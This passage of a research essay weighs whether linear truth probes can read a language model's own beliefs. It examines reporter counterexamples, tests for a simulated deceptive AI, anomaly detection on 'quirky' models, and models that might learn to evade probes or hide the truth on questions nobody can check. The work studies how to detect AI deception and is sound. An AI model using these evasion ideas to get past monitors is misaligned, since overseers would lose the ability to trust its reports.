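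Christiano accepted the first step, and the second on a suitable reading of "represent". He was less sure how easy the representation would be to decode. A probe is useful only if "report the truth" is a simpler function of the activations than "use what you know to give whatever answer the training rewards", and Burns's argument doesn't show that it is. A model could compute the right answer through a long chain of steps specific to each question, leaving no single place where a weighted sum of activations could separate true from false. Burns thought truth would be more like sentiment, which models represent in a simple way because it helps them predict text. Christiano still thought the hypothesis more likely than not, and said that scenarios in which every approach of this kind fails seemed "kind of crazy".

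Another reader suspected that a model would have little reason to represent truth as distinct from the worldview of the most accurate authors. The two differ when the best authors share an error. In the 1970s, for example, reliable medical writers blamed most stomach ulcers on stress and acid, but researchers later showed that a bacterium causes many of them. A model trained on text from that decade would not predict a textbook any better by contradicting its best sources. A probe could then generalise well to new questions and still repeat the errors those sources share. Burns agreed that this was probably the default in many settings, but thought that the truth itself would improve predictions in at least some, which might be enough. Patient records would be one such setting, since they show which patients recovered even when the results contradict the textbook.

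Smolin and Wilder found that their single hidden number explained the answers of more capable models better than those of less capable ones, which is some evidence that there is a belief to find. But they inferred this number from outputs, so it could come from a computation that no linear probe can read.

When the correct answers are known, probes can recover them from a model's activations even when the model is about to give a wrong answer. Mallen and colleagues used correct labels to train probes on the final-layer activations of their "quirky" models, which give wrong answers when the prompt names Bob but not when it names Alice. On hard questions, these probes had an AUROC of 0.862 with Bob's name in the prompt and 0.867 with Alice's. However, the labels came from human knowledge, so the probes may have been reading what a competent person would say.

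### A test on questions nobody can answer

Burns proposed two tests for picking out the model's belief from the last few candidate features. Suppose two features remain, one for what the model believes and one for what a human would say. The researcher takes difficult questions that only the model can answer, and doesn't need to know the answers. The human feature should be near 0.5, since people don't know the answers, while the model's own belief should be close to 0 or 1.

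A reader objected that people are often confident when they shouldn't be. Someone watching the vault camera sees a diamond and has no doubts, so a feature that predicts this person's belief would give as confident an answer as the feature for the model's own belief. Burns replied that researchers can choose the questions and should pick ones on which people clearly have no opinion. The reader conceded that this "might just work".

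A third feature, representing what a very well-informed person would conclude, would still be difficult to rule out. If the model has learned how experts reason, it may predict that they would reach a firm view on a question nobody has yet asked them. That feature would then pass the test along with the model's own belief.

A counterexample from the Alignment Research Center's prize poses a more general difficulty. In it, a reporter uses details of the predictor's state as a source of randomness to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible, and then answers every question as if that situation were real.

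Suppose a person who watched the video would think the diamond had a 50 percent chance of being fake. The human simulator would give that probability. The sampling reporter would answer "fake" with complete confidence in about half of such scenes and "real" in the rest, regardless of which diamonds are fake. It would therefore pass Burns's test. Consistency checks wouldn't catch it either, because its answers about a given scene would all describe the same imagined situation and so agree with one another.

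A linear probe can't simulate a human, because it only computes a weighted sum. The counterexample also assumes that simulating a human is simpler than translating what the model knows, which is false if the model stores the truth along a single direction.

But the model itself could do the sampling. A language model that writes in the voice of a confident pundit has to settle on an answer to a question the pundit knows nothing about, and that answer may then be easy to read from its activations. Linear probes can also be confident for a much more ordinary reason. Suppose a probe adds together two features, human belief and how pleasant a claim is, and applies σ to the sum:

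| Statement | Human belief | Pleasantness | Sum | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday truth, pleasant | 10 | 3 | 13 | Above 0.99 |
| Everyday truth, unpleasant | 10 | −3 | 7 | Above 0.99 |
| Everyday falsehood, pleasant | −10 | 3 | −7 | Below 0.01 |
| Open question, pleasant answer | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0.95 |
| Open question, unpleasant answer | 0 | −3 | −3 | 0.05 |

The probe is right about every everyday statement because human belief outweighs pleasantness. On open questions, human belief favours neither answer, so the probe confidently picks the more pleasant one. It would pass Burns's test, and it would be consistent under negation as long as the denial of a pleasant claim is unpleasant. Such a probe is plausible because Schouten and Bloem found that the most salient difference between answers in one dataset was how pleasant they were. Confidence on open questions is therefore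 evidence that a probe doesn't read human belief alone, but it doesn't show that the probe reads the model's belief.

### Other ways to settle the last bits

One suggestion from a reader would catch the pleasantness probe. If a feature treats P as true and also "if P then Q", it should treat Q as true. For probabilities, the requirement is

p(Q) ≥ p(P) + p(if P then Q) − 1

Let P be "the new drug shrinks tumours" and Q be "the new drug will be expensive". Suppose a probe gives P a probability of 0.95 because P is good news, and gives "if P, then Q" 0.90. To be consistent, it must give Q at least 0.85, so it fails the check if it gives Q 0.05 because Q is bad news. The reader expected a superhuman model's own beliefs to pass such checks more often than its representation of human beliefs, because people overlook the consequences of what they think. The reader also thought a model would put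 less work into making an imagined worldview coherent than into its own.

Christiano was hopeful about this approach because he thought that, if a model represents truth very simply, stricter consistency checks could easily rule out most rival features. Farquhar and colleagues expect the rivals to pass. Both could be right about different rivals. Ordinary people's opinions should fail some checks, while a careful expert's views might fail none that a researcher could think of. The checks could also reject the right feature, because a model may believe P and "if P then Q" without having concluded Q, particularly if it gets no chance to reason before the probe reads its activations.

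The model's own belief might also be picked out by its usefulness. Several entrants for the Alignment Research Center's prize proposed training a second AI system on the reporter's answers and rewarding the reporter if those answers helped the second system, for instance to predict future observations. For Burns's list, the test would be which feature best predicts instrument readings. The model's own belief should be better at predicting what a thermometer shows, and human belief at predicting what people write. The organisers' counterexample was a reporter that uses its answers as a code. It could answer questions that nobody can check, such as ones about the far side of the moon, in whatever pattern gave the second system the most information. A fixed linear probe that gives one number per statement has far less room to encode information this way, but it might still score well by reading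 a feature that is useful for prediction and has little to do with belief.

Burns's second test is meant to distinguish the model's own belief from a different feature, which represents what a deceptive AI system would say. He supposed that a researcher has found both but doesn't know which is which. Wherever the two disagree, the deceptive system would be lying. Burns guessed that a liar has to keep track of its lies. If so, the disagreements should be easier to predict from the model's activations when it simulates the deceptive system than when it simulates an honest one. The researcher could then identify the deceptive system by checking which simulation's activations predict the disagreements better.

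Burns offered this test only as a rough sketch, and it has several gaps. An honest system that understood the liar well could also predict where it would lie. A speaker who is sincerely wrong has no lies to keep track of, so the test can't tell the model's own belief from a human's. The test also works only if lying leaves a trace, but Cooney and colleagues suspect that some models trained to say false things do so by reflex. Burns also assumed that the simulated deceiver doesn't know about the test.

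Mallen and colleagues did find that their models' activations show when something unusual is going on. They took the scores of the probes at every layer as a list x, and measured how far each list lay from those for Alice's easy questions:

distance = √[(x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m)]

Here m is the average list for Alice's easy questions and S is the covariance, so a deviation counts for more if that combination of scores usually varies little. Using this distance, the detector distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.94 for probes trained on labels, although it had seen no examples of Bob. It was nearly perfect on most of the datasets where the two characters' answers differed clearly, and weaker on three where they did not. Bob's name appears in all the datasets, so the name alone is unlikely to explain the best results.

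This gives some support to the idea that false answers leave traces, but an unusual pattern doesn't necessarily mean the model is lying. A model that sincerely adopts Bob's rule might produce an equally unusual pattern. The researchers also found no significant difference in detection between their models, so we can infer little about whether lying would be easier or harder to detect in more capable ones.

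Readers raised the more worrying possibility that a deceptive model might never learn to represent the truth at all. It could appear to learn its tasks at a superhuman level during training and then, in use, produce only activations that fit what humans believe. There would then be no second feature for Burns's tests to distinguish from the first. Another reader pointed out that if developers trained a model until a probe stopped flagging it, they might teach it to evade the probe. Burns agreed that his proposal was not robust enough to train against, but thought that a method for reading an unaltered model would still be real progress.

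It may also be possible to avoid choosing. The reader who counted 2³⁰⁰ features suggested a detector that looks for any consistent point of view from which a plan is bad:

badness(x) = the highest consistency of any probe that separates x from plans that are obviously good

If the model believes that a plan is bad, its own belief is one such point of view, so the detector raises an alarm even if nobody knows which feature represents that belief. But it also raises a false alarm whenever a simulated human, or anyone else the model represents, would object to a harmless plan. With eight features, false alarms might be rare enough for the detector to be usable, but with thousands, almost any plan is likely to be bad from some point of view. The reader proposed excluding probes that are too complicated or not salient enough, which again raises the question of whether the model's own belief is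 salient.

### What changes with model size

Burns's argument is about models more capable than any he could test. The closest available evidence comes from comparing smaller models with larger ones, and it is mixed.

The most favourable result is from Mallen and colleagues, who found that probes trained on Alice's easy questions recovered more of the truth from Bob's hard ones when the base model was more capable. This supports the premise that the truth is on the list, in a form that a simple probe can find. They tested six sizes of Pythia, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, along with Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B. The trend is an average over several probing methods and a dozen datasets, some of which gave very noisy results, and even the largest of these models is small by the standards of 2026.

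Larger models may also represent other people's beliefs more clearly, which would weaken the premise that there are only a few features to tell apart. A feature too weakly represented to satisfy CCS in a small model could satisfy it in a large one and be mistaken for the model's own belief.

Long conversations appear to change truth-probe scores more in larger models. Lampinen and colleagues repeated their experiments on long conversations with three sizes of Gemma 3. Scores on the topic of the conversation reversed in the 27-billion-parameter model, reversed somewhat less strongly in the 12-billion model, and showed little reliable change in the 4-billion model. The researchers can't say whether size itself causes this or whether the smallest model makes poorer use of a long context. Results from Qwen3 14B could not settle the matter, because it got only 52 percent of the questions about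 consciousness right before any conversation began, so there was nothing to reverse.

This result is mainly evidence against the premise that researchers can make a complete list. A list made from short prompts records what each direction means in short prompts. If those meanings shift during a conversation, and shift further in more capable models, a direction that researchers identified as the model's own belief may represent a character's belief later in the conversation.

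Training can also change what a model treats as true, and the larger of two models changed more in most of the comparisons Sturgeon and colleagues made. In the table, lift is how far the scores of false statements moved towards the average score of true ones. The other columns show how often the model defended false claims when challenged.

| Training | Lift, Qwen 3 8B | Lift, Llama 3.3 70B | Defends, Qwen | Defends, Llama |
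|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play fine-tuning | 0.04 | 0.05 | 17% | 14% |
| Character training | 0.09 | 0.12 | 42% | 62% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.15 | 0.28 | 43% | 56% |

Role-play fine-tuning had about the same small effect on both models. The deeper kinds of training had more effect on Llama than on Qwen, even though Llama ended up giving fewer misaligned open-ended answers (6 percent, compared with Qwen's 10 percent). But the models come from different companies, so the difference may have nothing to do with size. The paper is also inconsistent about character training. According to one caption, the lift appears only in Llama, but the figure for Qwen in the text is also positive.

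Slocum and colleagues likewise report that beliefs implanted by training on synthetic documents stay as deep or become deeper as models grow, and that the method works even on models that know about it. These results are consistent with the premise that the model's own belief is on the list. If anything, a belief that a model defends and reasons from is a better candidate for the model's own. The results do weaken the link between belief and truth. Burns wanted a model's beliefs because he expected a superhuman model to be right, but a large model may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one if its training data supported it.

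The favourable and unfavourable trends could both continue, and how well a probe works depends on which is faster. In the earlier example, a model stores its own belief with strength t and predicted human belief with strength h. A statement that the model accepts and people reject scores 2(t² − h²), which is 10 when t = 3 and h = 2. If a larger model doubles both strengths, the score rises to 40 and the probe works better. If t doubles to 6 but h grows to 7, the score falls to −26, and the probe's output matches predicted human belief even though the model stores its own belief twice as strongly.

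The size comparisons can't show which of these is happening, because none of them measures both strengths in the same models. Larger models can look less truthful on some questions because they are better at imitating people. Asked what happens if you break a mirror, a small model may answer that the glass shatters, while a larger one may answer that you get seven years of bad luck. Soon after Burns published his argument, a group of researchers suggested a suitable experiment to him. It would run the same probe on models of many sizes to test whether the truth becomes easier to detect inside them while their answers get worse. To use the result here, one would also need a probe for the popular belief, and would need to check whether a probe trained on everyday facts comes to resemble that probe or the one for truth.

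### Going beyond human knowledge

All of these comparisons use questions that people can answer. Mallen and colleagues explain that where human experts struggle, there is no ground truth to measure progress against. Their hard questions instead involve, for example, larger numbers or less populous cities. Several of their difficulty measures predict how often models fail, but the researchers warn against treating these as measures of what people find hard. A probe that transfers from 12 + 5 to 4,812 + 3,377 works on a question that is harder for the model, but a person with a calculator could still label it.

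A common substitute is *sandwiching*, which uses questions that experts can answer but the people supervising the model can't. The supervisors stand in for humans overseeing a superhuman system, and the experts check afterwards who was right. This can rule out that a truth probe is reading a feature for what the supervisors think, but not one for what experts think, since the model's training data includes experts' writing too.

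Some questions have answers that don't depend on anyone's opinion. One reader suggested that Burns collect scientific claims that are undecided but likely to be settled soon, record a probe's output on them, and wait. In mathematics, researchers may not need to wait. If a model finds a proof and a computer checks it, researchers can label the theorem true even if no mathematician had a view on it. They could then take a probe trained only on everyday facts and test it on such theorems.

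Such a test would be stronger than Burns's test of confidence, because it would check whether the confident answers are right. Suppose the best human forecasters do no better than chance on 200 undecided claims, giving an AUROC of about 0.5. A feature that tracked their opinion would do no better, and neither would one that tracked pleasantness, unless good news happened to be more common than bad. A probe that scored 0.8 would have to be reading something the model had worked out itself. A score of 0.5 would be harder to interpret, because the model might not be able to predict the answers either. The researcher would first need to show that it can, for instance from its predictions when asked directly or from a second probe trained on some of the settled claims.

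The two kinds of question have different weaknesses. For claims about the future, a model with access to recent text may have already seen the outcome or a good hint of it. For mathematics, a probe might respond to phrasing, because true and false conjectures often look different, so each theorem would need to be paired with a false statement in nearly the same words. A good result on either kind of question also wouldn't show whether the model represents claims about its own intentions as simply as it represents theorems.

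Even then, the test could cover only questions whose answers eventually become known. Mallen and colleagues describe a model that would pass every such test and still be dangerous. It relies throughout on an internal process that doesn't track the truth but departs from it only on questions that nobody can check. Their experiments with Alice and Bob don't cover this case, because the trained models gave wrong answers to questions that people could check.
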